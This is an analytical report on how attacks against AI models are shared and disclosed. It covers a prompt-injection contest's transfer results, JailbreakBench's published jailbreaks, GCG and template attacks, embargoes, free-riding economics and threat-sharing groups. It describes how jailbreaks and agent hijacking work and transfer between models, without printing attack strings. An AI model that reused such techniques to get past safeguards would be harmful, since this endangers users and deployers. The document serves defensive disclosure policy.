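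Proven attack strings helped much more than descriptions of strategies. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, both about five times the contestants' success rates on the same models. The comparison is rough because the rerun included attacks that had already beaten the same model, while the contestants' rates include their early drafts. Contestants probably also knew most of the strategies already, so a novice might learn more from the list. But the difference is large enough to support publishing descriptions more freely than strings.

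The researchers gave only general descriptions of their most dangerous material, five groups of near-identical attacks that each worked across several scenarios and models. They said they did this to prevent misuse.

### Attacks on the strongest models

The same rerun gives a fuller picture of how much better attacks transfer from robust models to weak ones than the other way round.

| Model on which the attack first worked | Success on other models | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 |
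|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% to 81% | Not applicable |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% to 69% | Above 10% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | Above 10% on each | 1% to 5% |
| Qwen3 VL | 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that to get past strong safety training, an attack must exploit something basic about how models follow instructions, and that other models share this weakness. An attack on a weaker model can rely on a simpler trick that better training already prevents. The contestants who beat Opus 4.5 may also simply have been the most skilled. Only 44 attacks in the rerun came from Opus 4.5, so its exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

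The entries defenders need most are also the most dangerous to publish. An attack string that beats the strongest model will probably break many weaker products as well, so their developers would benefit from seeing it, but an attacker could use it against all of these systems.

### How the organizers divided the data

The organizers responded with tiered release, giving some audiences more detail about the attacks than others. The public got the test environment and 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model. Each lab got the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and the UK and US government institutes got everything. Threat-sharing groups often mark such limits with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of color labels for how far a recipient may pass something on.

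The institutes were a sensible choice for the complete set. They don't sell models, so they have no competitor to embarrass, and they already handle similar material. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes a team of specialists who work with the companies to find vulnerabilities. Burges Salmon, a law firm, reports that the institute used non-public access to test the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and found more than a dozen vulnerabilities.

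Whether an attack was published broadly depended on its risk. Only about a third of the benchmark's 276 attacks on Qwen passed the test for publication. However, the researchers ran each attack only once per model, and an attack that fails once may work on the next try. If an attack had an independent 5% chance of success on each of the ten closed models, it would fail on all ten, and so qualify for publication, with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An attacker who tried it 50 times on one of those models would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Running each attack several times per model would have made the test much more reliable.

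The test also considered only closed models. The 95 attacks worked on Qwen, which anyone can download and build into a product, and some may work on other open-weight models too. Since nobody can update the copies already in use, the rule protected customers of closed models better than people who run Qwen. Those people can at least use the attacks to test their own systems for free.

Each lab received only the attacks that had beaten its own models in the contest, even if those attacks also threatened other labs' models. Under these rules, Anthropic received the attacks on Opus 4.5 but OpenAI did not, although those attacks worked on every other model at least 44% of the time. OpenAI may still have received similar attacks, because contestants often tried similar texts on several models. But giving each lab every attack that worked on its models in the rerun would have matched the data more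 closely to the risk, and would have revealed a competitor's weaknesses only where the lab shared them.

### Small developers and independent researchers

In the break-even example, a closed group's result worsened from 50 to 70 when it reached fewer defenders. The Arena's tiers leave out most of the companies that build products on somebody else's model. These companies benefit if the model's developer uses the data to improve the model, but they get little help with the parts they control, such as which tools the agent has and which actions need confirmation.

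The organizers' offer to test models on the full benchmark partly fills this gap. But a developer can't tell from a score of 12% which strings succeeded or what they made the agent do, so the score is of limited use for repairs. The tester could also give the developer the few strings that worked on its own product, as the organizers applied the same principle to the labs. An attacker could pose as a small developer to get these strings, so the tester would have to check who was asking.

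Independent researchers outside the tiers can't check the transfer results without the unpublished attacks. The public sample is a poor substitute because the organizers selected weak attacks for it, and a filter trained on those 95 attacks might perform badly against the ones that beat Opus 4.5. These researchers also can't find mistakes in the data, such as attacks that the automatic judge wrongly recorded as successes.

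### JailbreakBench's open archive

By contrast, *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) published the full text of jailbreaks, along with the models' responses, the success rates and the number of queries each attack needed. Other researchers had often withheld such prompts, which made their results impossible to reproduce, and a popular website that collected jailbreaks had gone offline. *HarmBench* also released its attack strings, after the first version of the paper.

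Chao and colleagues shared the archive with leading AI companies before making it public. They gave three reasons for thinking that openness would do more good than harm:

- The code for most of the attacks was already public, so attackers could produce the prompts themselves.
- Most of the information that the prompts extracted was available through search engines.
- Developers could make models more resistant by training them on the strings.

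The argument about public code is persuasive for some methods but not others. PAIR needed an average of 34 queries to attack the open-weight model Vicuna, so publishing its output saved an attacker very little work. GCG, which produces strings of apparently meaningless characters, used about 256,000 queries and 17 million tokens (word fragments). A finished GCG string therefore saves a novice a lot of computing and some programming, although these strings worked on only 4% of target behaviors on GPT-4.

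The argument about search engines concerns the 100 target behaviors in the benchmark and held up well for 2024 models. It is weaker when the archive contains a template, because a reader can replace a harmless test request with a worse one. It also weakens as models become able to give help that a search engine can't.

Training on strings helps, but only narrowly, given how badly filters did on attacks from unfamiliar sources. The archive does contain one encouraging example, a well-known role-playing template from the website that worked on 90% of the target behaviors on Vicuna and on none on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably blocked the template because it was so popular. If so, publicity protected almost all of OpenAI's users from it but did little for people who ran Vicuna. The archive also included strings from a newer method that succeeded on 78% of the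 behaviors on GPT-4, so some of its contents still worked when it was released.

Developers get private notice only of the attacks in the original collection. Contributors submit new attack strings by opening an issue in the project's public code repository, so a new attack can become public before anyone has warned the developer. The archive would need a private submission channel to give developers time to respond.

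Some attack papers blank out the harmful request but keep the template. The request is the part an attacker can most easily supply. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses templates with a slot for the request.

### Coordinated disclosure and embargoes

Software researchers' standard way of handling an unrepaired flaw is coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, gives the vendor a limited time to repair it, and then publishes. The period of silence is called an embargo. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes the same procedure for flaws that its models find in open-source projects. If several vendors have the same flaw, a coordinator can contact them all, as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done since 1988.

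An embargo combines two rows of the break-even table. During the embargo, only a closed group has the attack, so the number of attempts stays low while vendors reduce the unprotected share. By the time the attack is released openly, most deployments should be protected, so the new attempts that follow do less damage. The deadline also keeps pressure on vendors.

People who find flaws in AI systems often can't use this procedure. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the only leading developers with a real channel for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounty programs for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must be accepted and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement prohibits participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without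 the company's consent. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may therefore be unable to warn the other companies. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave both find jailbreaks professionally, so they have a stake in the matter, but they don't criticize every program. They praise Anthropic's newer program for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies. For other programs' agreements, they propose a form of tiered release. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but could describe their work in general terms after the developer fixes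 the problem or a set period passes. They could also tell governments and other affected developers.

Reporting an AI flaw to every affected vendor is harder than the small number of leading developers suggests. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. It found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when those competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Someone who found an attack like the Arena's simulation template, which worked on nine models, would have to contact each developer separately. The reporting forms also vary in length, from 7 fields in one of OpenAI's to 53 in MITRE ATLAS's.

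Longpre and colleagues built a tool called FLARE-AI that produces one report and sends it to whichever developers, coordinators and databases the finder selects. It doesn't store reports centrally, because a collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a related system in which recipients subscribe to labels. Meta, for example, would get every report about Llama 3.3. Such tools could bring more developers into an embargo, but Longpre and colleagues warn that large organizations will find it easier than small ones to connect their systems to machine-readable reports.

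### When a model weakness counts as fixed

An embargo needs an end date, which in software is usually the date of the patch or a deadline for producing one. But developers and researchers disagree about how long it takes to fix a weakness in a model, and sometimes about whether there is anything to fix.

Google has declined to run a disclosure program for jailbreaks, saying that fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, which looks like the result Peng and colleagues got with rapid response. Both sides may be right, because a developer can often retrain a filter quickly to stop a recorded jailbreak and its close variants, but nobody knows how to remove the underlying weakness.

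Some flaws are fixed very quickly. According to Burges Salmon, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker control a user's session. The attack combined ordinary software flaws with hijacking of the agent and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, probably partly because an engineer can close an ordinary software flaw even if the model would still obey the attacker's planted instruction.

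When a weakness is entirely in the model, somebody has to choose a threshold for calling it fixed. If a developer reduces an injection's success rate from 40% to 2% per attempt, an ordinary user is much safer, but an attacker who can retry a hundred times will still usually succeed. A later version of the model could also become vulnerable again. If the model is open-weight, most copies may never have a defense.

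Some AI vendors don't treat certain attacks as flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, lists seven vendors that exclude certain attacks because they result from expected model behavior. Someone who reports such an attack has no fix to wait for before publishing it.

An embargo could end on a fixed date even if the developer hasn't finished the repair, with the progress of the repair determining how much detail the finder publishes. The finder could publish the technique after, say, 90 days, since defenders can restrict their agents without waiting for the model's developer. The finder would withhold the exact attack string until its measured success rate had fallen below an agreed level. This keeps pressure on the developer without giving attackers a string that still works. Someone other than the developer would have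 to measure the success rate, because the developer benefits from reporting a low one.

The length of the embargo should also depend on how serious the attack is, but there is no agreed scale for measuring seriousness. Anthropic has published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It rates a jailbreak partly by how much it adds to what attackers can already get elsewhere, so the rating can fall over time. SecurityBrief UK reports that the draft uses Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, as an example. A model that identified the flaw before its public disclosure would have given attackers a major advantage, but one that identifies it today gives them none because ordinary scanners can find it too. By this standard, a curator should review withheld entries regularly and release those that have become common knowledge.

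### Publishing the warning without the method

In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and published almost no details, withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

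Although these weaknesses are in cryptography rather than AI systems, the choice about release is the same. The announcement resembles an entry that records only a target behavior. Defenders can still respond by moving to newer standards that rely on different mathematics, without knowing how the attack works. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned. Until most organizations have done the same, publishing the method would add attackers faster than defenders could respond.

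Anthropic had made a different choice in July 2026, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* gave details of an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and of another on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so other cryptographers could check the work at little risk.

The main problem with the December decision is that secrecy may not last. Two companies found such weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that a third could too, and anyone looking now knows there is something to find. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that American labs are not the only ones doing such research. Secrecy also leaves organizations that must decide how much to spend on an early move without a public description of the attack, so they can't judge the urgency for themselves.

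## Free-riding: who contributes and who only takes

Before a hospital can share a new attack it has found on its AI agent, its staff must reproduce the attack, remove patient details, write an account and perhaps consult a lawyer. The hospital pays for this work, while the other members of a sharing group get the result for free, so each member has a reason to wait for someone else to do it.

### Fifty members and a $10,000 contribution

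Suppose a group has 50 members, and a contribution costs the contributor $10,000 and is worth $2,000 to each member, including the contributor. The group gains 50 × $2,000 = $100,000, ten times the cost, but the contributor receives only $2,000 of that and ends up $8,000 worse off.

If all 50 members contribute once, each gets $100,000 worth of information for $10,000, a net gain of $90,000. A member who stops contributing while the others continue still gets $98,000 worth and pays nothing, which is $8,000 better. Every member gains the same $8,000 by stopping, however many of the others contribute. If they all stop, each member's net gain falls from $90,000 to zero.

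If a contribution costs *c* and is worth *v* to each of *n* members, the group benefits when nv > c, but a member acting alone contributes only when v > c. In a group of 50 where a contribution costs $10,000, nobody makes one worth between $200 and $10,000 per member, although the group would gain from it. If one member valued the information at $15,000, that member would contribute and the other 49 would benefit too. A single keen contributor may therefore be enough for a best-shot good such as the discovery of an attack.

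Reading a shared library doesn't use it up, so one with ten contributors and ten thousand readers works well if the ten supply what the rest need. Free-riding does harm when it leaves the library without attacks that someone could have contributed.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that members of a large group usually won't contribute to a shared benefit just because they all want it. Large groups that succeed tend to use selective incentives, which reward only those who contribute or penalize only those who don't. For example, a union that wins higher pay for a whole workplace may also offer insurance only to its members.

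In the example, a selective incentive has to be worth more than $8,000 to the contributor. The other 49 members could pay for it with about $165 each and still be more than $1,800 ahead. But a public library, unlike a club, can't exclude people who refuse to pay, so the members have the same reason to avoid the fee as to avoid contributing.

A club can also encourage contributions by letting only contributors read the library. Members would then give up $8,000 to get $98,000 worth of other people's work. However, this rule excludes a small clinic with nothing to contribute, and it rewards members for sending in anything, however poor.

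### When sharing replaces a firm's own spending

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, showed that free-riding can occur even when contributing costs nothing. In their model, two firms each decide how much to spend on security and pass on part of what they learn. Firm *i* chooses its spending *xᵢ* to minimize

P(xᵢ, θⱼxⱼ)Lᵢ + xᵢ.

Here *Lᵢ* is the firm's loss from a breach, *P* is the probability of a breach, *xⱼ* is the other firm's spending, and *θⱼ* is the share of its knowledge that the other firm passes on.

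In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge replaces a dollar of the firm's own spending. Suppose two firms would each spend $100,000 alone. If each shares half of what it learns, each spends about $66,700 and receives about $33,300 worth of knowledge from the other. Both are as secure as they would be alone and spend a third less.

If the first firm stops sharing, the second receives nothing and goes back to spending $100,000. Half of that still benefits the first firm, which can cut its own spending to $50,000. The first firm saves about $16,700 by stopping, and the second gains nothing by continuing to share. Gordon and colleagues conclude that when firms choose freely how much to share, the only equilibrium is no sharing. A firm that shares is worse off because its better-informed partner spends less and then has less to offer in return.

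Sharing can even make a firm less secure. In one numerical example, a firm that receives shared knowledge cuts its security spending by about 8%, and its probability of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still gains financially, because it saves more than the increase in its expected losses. But the model includes only the firm's own losses, and when a hospital's AI agent leaks files, patients bear much of the harm. A hospital would be saving money in the same way if it dropped its own adversarial testing because it could replay attacks from a public archive. The failures of published defenses against adaptive attacks suggest that dropping those tests would be unwise.

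Gordon and colleagues also work out a selective incentive that would solve the problem in theory. The group charges each member for the losses that other members actually suffer, and pays it a fixed sum equal to the losses those other members would expect if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount. Members then take one another's losses into account, and the expected charges and payments cancel out. But the group would need to know every member's potential losses and chance of a breach, and most members don't know these even for themselves. Simpler options include subsidies that depend on how much a firm shares and variable membership fees.

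### Competitors who share

Gordon and colleagues assume that a firm neither gains nor loses when its partner suffers a breach, but real competitors may pick up each other's customers. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, found that competition can increase sharing, though one might expect it to have the opposite effect.

In their model, two rivals choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set their prices. A firm that shares may lose customers if news of its breaches leaks. But sharing makes customers more confident in the other firm's product, which lets that firm raise its price and puts less pressure on the first firm to cut its own. This effect matters most when the products are close substitutes, so the model predicts more sharing in more competitive industries. Larger firms also share more, because they benefit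 on more sales. When one firm shares more, the other shares and invests more too, whereas in Gordon's model the partner spends less.

These results depend on customers responding well to sharing. If sharing reduces demand for the partner's product, the only symmetric equilibrium is again no sharing. Even when customers respond well, firms never share everything, because of the risk of leaks. Gal-Or and Ghose mention a hacker who intercepted documents from the CERT Coordination Center and posted details of a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list.

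Gordon's model seems closer to the hospital's situation, since few patients choose a hospital for its contributions to an attack library. Gal-Or and Ghose's model fits security vendors better, because their customers buy protection and may notice who is sharing. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports of flaws to competitors, although Gal-Or and Ghose's model implies that the leading labs should share a lot, because they are large and sell similar products. Customers may not notice such sharing, or the labs may worry more about leaks than the model allows for.

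### Counting contributions

A group that wants to reward contributors has to measure what they contribute, and the easiest measure is the number of entries. Al-Ibrahim, Mohaisen and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Free Riding*, argue that this misses members who send a lot of useless material. They propose a weighted score with four parts:

- correctness, or whether the entry's label agrees with a trusted reference
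- relevance, or whether the entry concerns threats that other members care about
- utility, or how informative the entry is
- uniqueness, or whether somebody has already submitted it

Al-Ibrahim and colleagues tried the first three on the labels that antivirus vendors had given to about 12,000 malware samples from 11 families. Some vendors with very high volume had quality scores close to zero, while others contributed less but scored well. They call the high-volume, low-scoring vendors potential free-riders.

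That label is probably too harsh. The vendors were labeling files for a public scanning service, and a vendor could score badly for using a generic name for a family that the reference called something else. The researchers also chose the weights themselves, counting a sample from a targeted attack five times as much as one from a tool that floods websites with traffic. Still, the results show that volume is a poor guide to quality.

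Volume is probably an even worse guide to the value of a contribution for AI attacks, because a language model can reword one jailbreak a thousand times in minutes. Most of these versions would add little, since defenders can generate their own. A curator could measure uniqueness by technique rather than by text. Correctness should be easier to judge than for malware labels, since the curator can run the attack on its target model.

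*Rethinking Information Sharing for Actionable Threat Intelligence* (2017) points out that a member who sends stale data isn't a free-rider in the usual sense but still contributes too little. In a library of attacks on AI systems, attacks on a model its developer has retired are a close equivalent of stale data.

### The record of Automated Indicator Sharing

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free system for exchanging threat indicators, since 2016, following a 2015 law on information sharing. Threat indicators are data that help defenders recognize an attack, such as a malicious domain name. Contributing is voluntary, and participants who send nothing receive the same public collection as those who send millions of indicators. AIS therefore lacks the most obvious selective incentive, which would be to give contributors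 more access than non-contributors.

The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CISA.

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
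| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The indicator counts are rough. The 2024 total adds three overlapping collections, so it may count the same indicator more than once. Auditors could not confirm the 2020 figure, partly because CISA's own staff had no direct access to the databases (DHS Office of Inspector General, *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing*, 2022).

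Two participants account for most of the change since 2021 in the number of indicators shared. In 2022, a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped contributing, and the total fell by 9.1 million. In March 2024, a private cybersecurity platform joined and began passing on data from its customers. That year it supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million.

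The contribution game predicts this dependence on one large supplier at a time. Most members had little reason to contribute, and the platform could probably forward data it had already collected with very little effort. But free-riding can't easily explain why participants left, since a free-rider would stay and keep taking the data. Between 2020 and 2021 the number of participants halved, while the number of indicators fell by only 18%, so most of those who left had probably sent little. Apparently they didn't find even free data useful enough to stay.

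Poor quality is one likely reason. Organizations interviewed for the 2022 review told auditors that most indicators came without enough context to act on. Some indicators flagged harmless activity. The participants interviewed for the 2025 review found AIS useful, but only 10 of the 135 that auditors approached gave feedback, and the review didn't survey those who had left.

Some participants may have found a better source. In *Enabling Threat-Informed Cybersecurity*, Duffy, a CISA official, writes that commercial products now meet most organizations' needs and that security staff value context over volume. CISA has an interest in this explanation, but it is plausible. If it is right, part of the decline did not harm defenders.

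Half the participants in AIS had left by the end of 2021. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* says that CISA stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without explanation, and that at least one major stakeholder had never heard of it. The pause in promotion doesn't explain the earlier departures, but it may help explain why CISA failed to replace those participants.

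The Record reports that the agency that withdrew in 2022 had unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system to AIS, so it doesn't fit the usual picture of a free-rider either. Smaller agencies and companies wanted to contribute and could email a report, but they lacked the staff to convert it into the format that AIS requires. CISA officials also told auditors that some federal agencies would share only within their own sector, and that others thought they had nothing unique to offer. In a simple count, all of these look like free-riders, but an easier submission form would help the smaller organizations more than a penalty would.

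Running AIS costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. This overstates the cost per user, because many organizations receive the data indirectly through an ISAC or a commercial product. Still, a library can be expensive to run even if it pays nothing for contributions.

AIS has survived so far, but its future is uncertain. *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General, December 2025) found that most of the departments it covered had used AIS to receive indicators in 2023 and 2024, although the Treasury and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had not. CISA told auditors that it had no near-term plan to close AIS, and it intends to combine the system with commercial feeds on a new platform. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on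 critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency has since set a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities while it rebuilds after staffing cuts.

### Reputation, customers and prizes

People who contribute attacks on AI systems often have selective incentives that AIS didn't provide. Researchers gain reputation, security vendors gain customers, and labs pay prizes. For these contributors, *v* can exceed *c* even if they care nothing about the other readers. That probably explains why so many public collections of attacks already exist, although nobody appears to have measured who contributes to them and who only reads. Each incentive also leaves some useful work undone.

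Researchers get most of the credit for a benchmark when the paper comes out and very little for maintaining it. Suppose a curator wants to recheck 1,000 entries on ten new models, with five tries each. A computer can do these 50,000 runs cheaply. But if the automatic judge can't reliably score 5% of them and a person needs 15 minutes to review each of those, the review takes 625 hours, or about four months of full-time work. The curator would have a more accurate list but probably wouldn't get a new paper out of it.

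Government backing doesn't guarantee good maintenance either. Starks (2026) reports in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that CISA published a plan in September 2026 to improve data quality in the public register of software vulnerabilities as the number of entries surged. Outside experts were skeptical, partly because the agency had not released baseline measurements for judging progress.

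Contributors also gain more reputation from attacks that work. Suppose 20 teams independently try a useless technique, and each has a 5% chance of recording a success through luck or a judging error. The chance that at least one team records a success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If only successful teams publish, the library will then contain a useless technique that appears to work. Competitions partly fix this, because the platform can log every attempt, including failures.

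Security vendors have a different bias. An impressive attack on a famous product attracts customers, so vendors have good reason to find such attacks and contribute them to public catalogs, as Zenity did with its techniques for MITRE ATLAS. They have much less reason to publish attacks that their own filters miss. They may also withhold data that gives them an advantage over competitors, as Lakera does with the raw logs of its game Gandalf.

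Prizes are the most direct selective incentive, since the money goes only to those who contribute. They can attract skilled people who don't want to write papers. But the sponsor decides which attacks earn money. Labs mainly pay for attacks on their own models, so nobody is likely to offer a prize for breaking a hospital's scheduling agent. A prize can also pay for finding an attack that the sponsor then keeps private.

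These incentives do little to encourage a company to report a real attack on its own product. That company may be the only one that knows how the text reached the agent, which tools made the damage worse and what stopped the attack. But it is unlikely to get a research paper out of the incident, nobody gives it a prize for admitting a failure, and it may lose customers.

Suppose a contribution of this kind in the group of 50 still costs $10,000 to prepare but also carries a 2% chance of bad publicity that would cost the company $1 million, raising the expected cost to $30,000. The group still gains $100,000, but a selective incentive now has to be worth more than $28,000 to the contributor, three and a half times as much as before.

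Companies sometimes describe their own weaknesses, as Microsoft did in its ATLAS case study and Anthropic did in its paper on improved filters. But the Microsoft case was an exercise, and Anthropic could report a fix along with the failure. Both companies could present the disclosure as evidence of good security work, which a hospital can't do when it has just leaked patient files and has no complete fix.

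Anonymous reporting would reduce the risk of bad publicity. AIS already removes the names of its sources unless they agree to be named. But anonymity also takes away the public credit that motivates researchers and vendors, so a library that wants all of these contributors would need to let each choose whether to be named.

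## Trust and quality control in threat-sharing groups

Before a hospital tells other organizations how its AI agent leaked patient files, it has to trust that nobody will use the report against it or make it public. Those organizations have to trust that the report is true, because they may spend days changing their own systems in response. Both have to trust the curator to be fair, which includes holding a small hospital and a large security vendor to the same standards.

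A measure that builds one kind of trust may not build another. Background checks can keep criminals out of a group, but a member who passed them can still report a false alarm by mistake. Testing every reported attack catches many mistakes but doesn't stop anyone from leaking what the group shares.

### How ISACs build trust

Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) date from the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), which President Clinton signed on May 22. It told officials to encourage the owners of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, to set up a private center for exchanging reports of attacks. It left the design to the companies and suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a model. The center would have no regulatory or law-enforcement role, would remove sensitive details before passing reports on, and would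 keep a library of historical data.

These features make reporting less risky. A bank, for example, is more likely to describe a break-in to a body that can't fine it. But the separation from law enforcement was incomplete, because under the directive, the center was also expected to pass information to a new warning center at the FBI.

The directive mentioned a single center, but individual sectors formed their own. The Financial Services ISAC (FS-ISAC) started in 1999. Its chief executive told the US Senate that FS-ISAC had about 7,000 member organizations and that the National Council of ISACs comprised 24 bodies (Nelson, 2018, *Testimony of Bill Nelson*). FS-ISAC doesn't name members or attribute data to them without their permission.

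A group of 7,000 is too large for its members to know one another, and the risk of a leak grows with every member. FS-ISAC deals with this partly through what Nelson calls "circles of trust", smaller groups for people in the same role or type of institution, though the one for community banks and credit unions still has thousands of members.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the color labels of the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). The 2022 version replaced the WHITE label with CLEAR and added AMBER+STRICT, as CISA's *TLP 2.0 User Guide* (2023) explains. The definitions below come from FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, and the last column contains suggestions for possible uses in an attack library.

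| Label | Who may have the information | Possible use in an attack library |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it from the source | One hospital's account of its own leak |
| AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organization, where people need to know | An attack string that works on a product its vendor is still repairing |
| AMBER | The same, plus the organization's clients | A string that a security firm needs to protect its customers |
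| GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | A technique that few attackers know yet |
| CLEAR | Anyone | A description of a well-known technique |

A recipient who wants to share information more widely than the label allows must get the source's explicit permission. The labels don't encrypt anything or block access, so they work only if recipients follow them. Information labeled GREEN can also spread further than a contributor expects, because FIRST says to assume that "community" means the whole cybersecurity community if nobody has defined it. A contributor who shares a working attack under GREEN may therefore be trusting many strangers with it.

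One entry can have several labels. CIRCL's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) version 2* (2023), a guide from Luxembourg's computer incident response center, says to mark each line separately if a document mixes labels. A curator could therefore label the description of a technique CLEAR and the attack string AMBER. CIRCL also has a tag for the Chatham House Rule, under which recipients may use the information but may not reveal who supplied it.

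### Why members of a Swiss ISAC share

The best survey evidence on what makes members share is *To share or not to share* (Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues, 2019), a study of MELANI-net, the Swiss national ISAC. Its members are senior security managers who must pass government background checks, and membership and sharing are voluntary. When someone posts a threat on the internal message board, other members can comment, and those who want the details arrange to meet in person, sometimes over lunch.

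In late 2017, 262 of the 424 members (62%) answered the survey, which asked how often they shared their own knowledge and how often they commented on what others had shared. The average answer on commenting fell between "rarely" (less than 10% of opportunities) and "occasionally" (about 30%), so even in a closed group of vetted professionals, most members did not comment often. The table gives the results when Mermoud and colleagues considered all the factors together.

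| What the member believes | Link with sharing their own knowledge | Link with commenting on others' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Other members will help me in return | Positive | Positive |
| Sharing takes too much time and effort | Negative | Strongly negative |
| Sharing will bring me better pay or job security | Positive | None found |
| My colleagues' information is reliable and useful | Positive | None found |
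| Sharing makes the organization safer | None found | Positive |
| Sharing improves my reputation in the group | None found | None found |

The result on effort is probably the most useful to a curator, because shortening a form is easier than making members more generous. It also fits the experience of Automated Indicator Sharing, where smaller organizations wanted to contribute but lacked the staff to convert their reports. The result on reputation is more surprising, given how much reputation motivates researchers who publish attacks. Mermoud and colleagues point out that their questions about reputation came from a study of public forums and may not suit a private group. Members may also value praise less when nobody outside the group can hear it.

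The survey provides little evidence on whether members fear misuse. One question asked whether colleagues would take advantage of shared knowledge, but the researchers dropped it because the answers didn't fit statistically with those to the other questions on trust. People who were very worried about misuse may also never have joined. The study covers one center at one time and relies on members' own accounts, so it can't show that any of these beliefs causes people to share. Mermoud and colleagues nevertheless warn against making sharing compulsory, since members could comply by sending irrelevant, late or false information.

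### The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition

In March 2020, Joshua Saxe of the security company Sophos opened a Slack workspace for people who wanted to fight pandemic-themed cybercrime. Anyone could join, and nobody checked the employers and job titles that members gave. Within three months, the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition had more than 4,000 members. Its main product was a free blocklist of malicious web domains for use in security software. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) joined the coalition openly as researchers and tracked the list. Their paper, *Helping hands*, describes the coalition as the largest volunteer community of its kind known at the time.

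Members could submit domains through a group on the sharing platform AlienVault. The organizers admitted 738 people to this group, but only 47 submitted anything, and 10 of them made 90% of the submissions. Security companies, including Symantec and Microsoft, submitted far more domains. Only 1.23% of the domains on the blocklist came from the AlienVault group, so the coalition mostly collected domains the industry already had.

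Volunteers checked submissions by hand at first. In April the organizers moved to an automatic check with VirusTotal, a service that compares the results of many security scanners. They listed a domain if at least 10 scanners flagged it as malicious and dropped it if fewer than 4 did. Volunteers were supposed to review the cases in between, though Bouwman and colleagues doubt that they could keep up.

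The check kept false alarms low. The researchers visited 250 newly listed domains within four hours of listing and judged only 3 to be legitimate, although 71% were already offline and therefore hard to judge. But only 5.14% of the domains that members submitted through AlienVault reached the list.

Requiring votes from 10 of VirusTotal's 84 scanners is a strict test, because only 23 of them recognized more than 5% of the domains on the list. For a rough calculation, suppose 21 useful scanners work independently. If each has a 60% chance of recognizing a familiar kind of malicious site, the site gets at least 10 votes about 92% of the time. If each has only a 25% chance of recognizing a new kind, that falls to about 2%. The check would therefore reject most of what an extra source of information could add.

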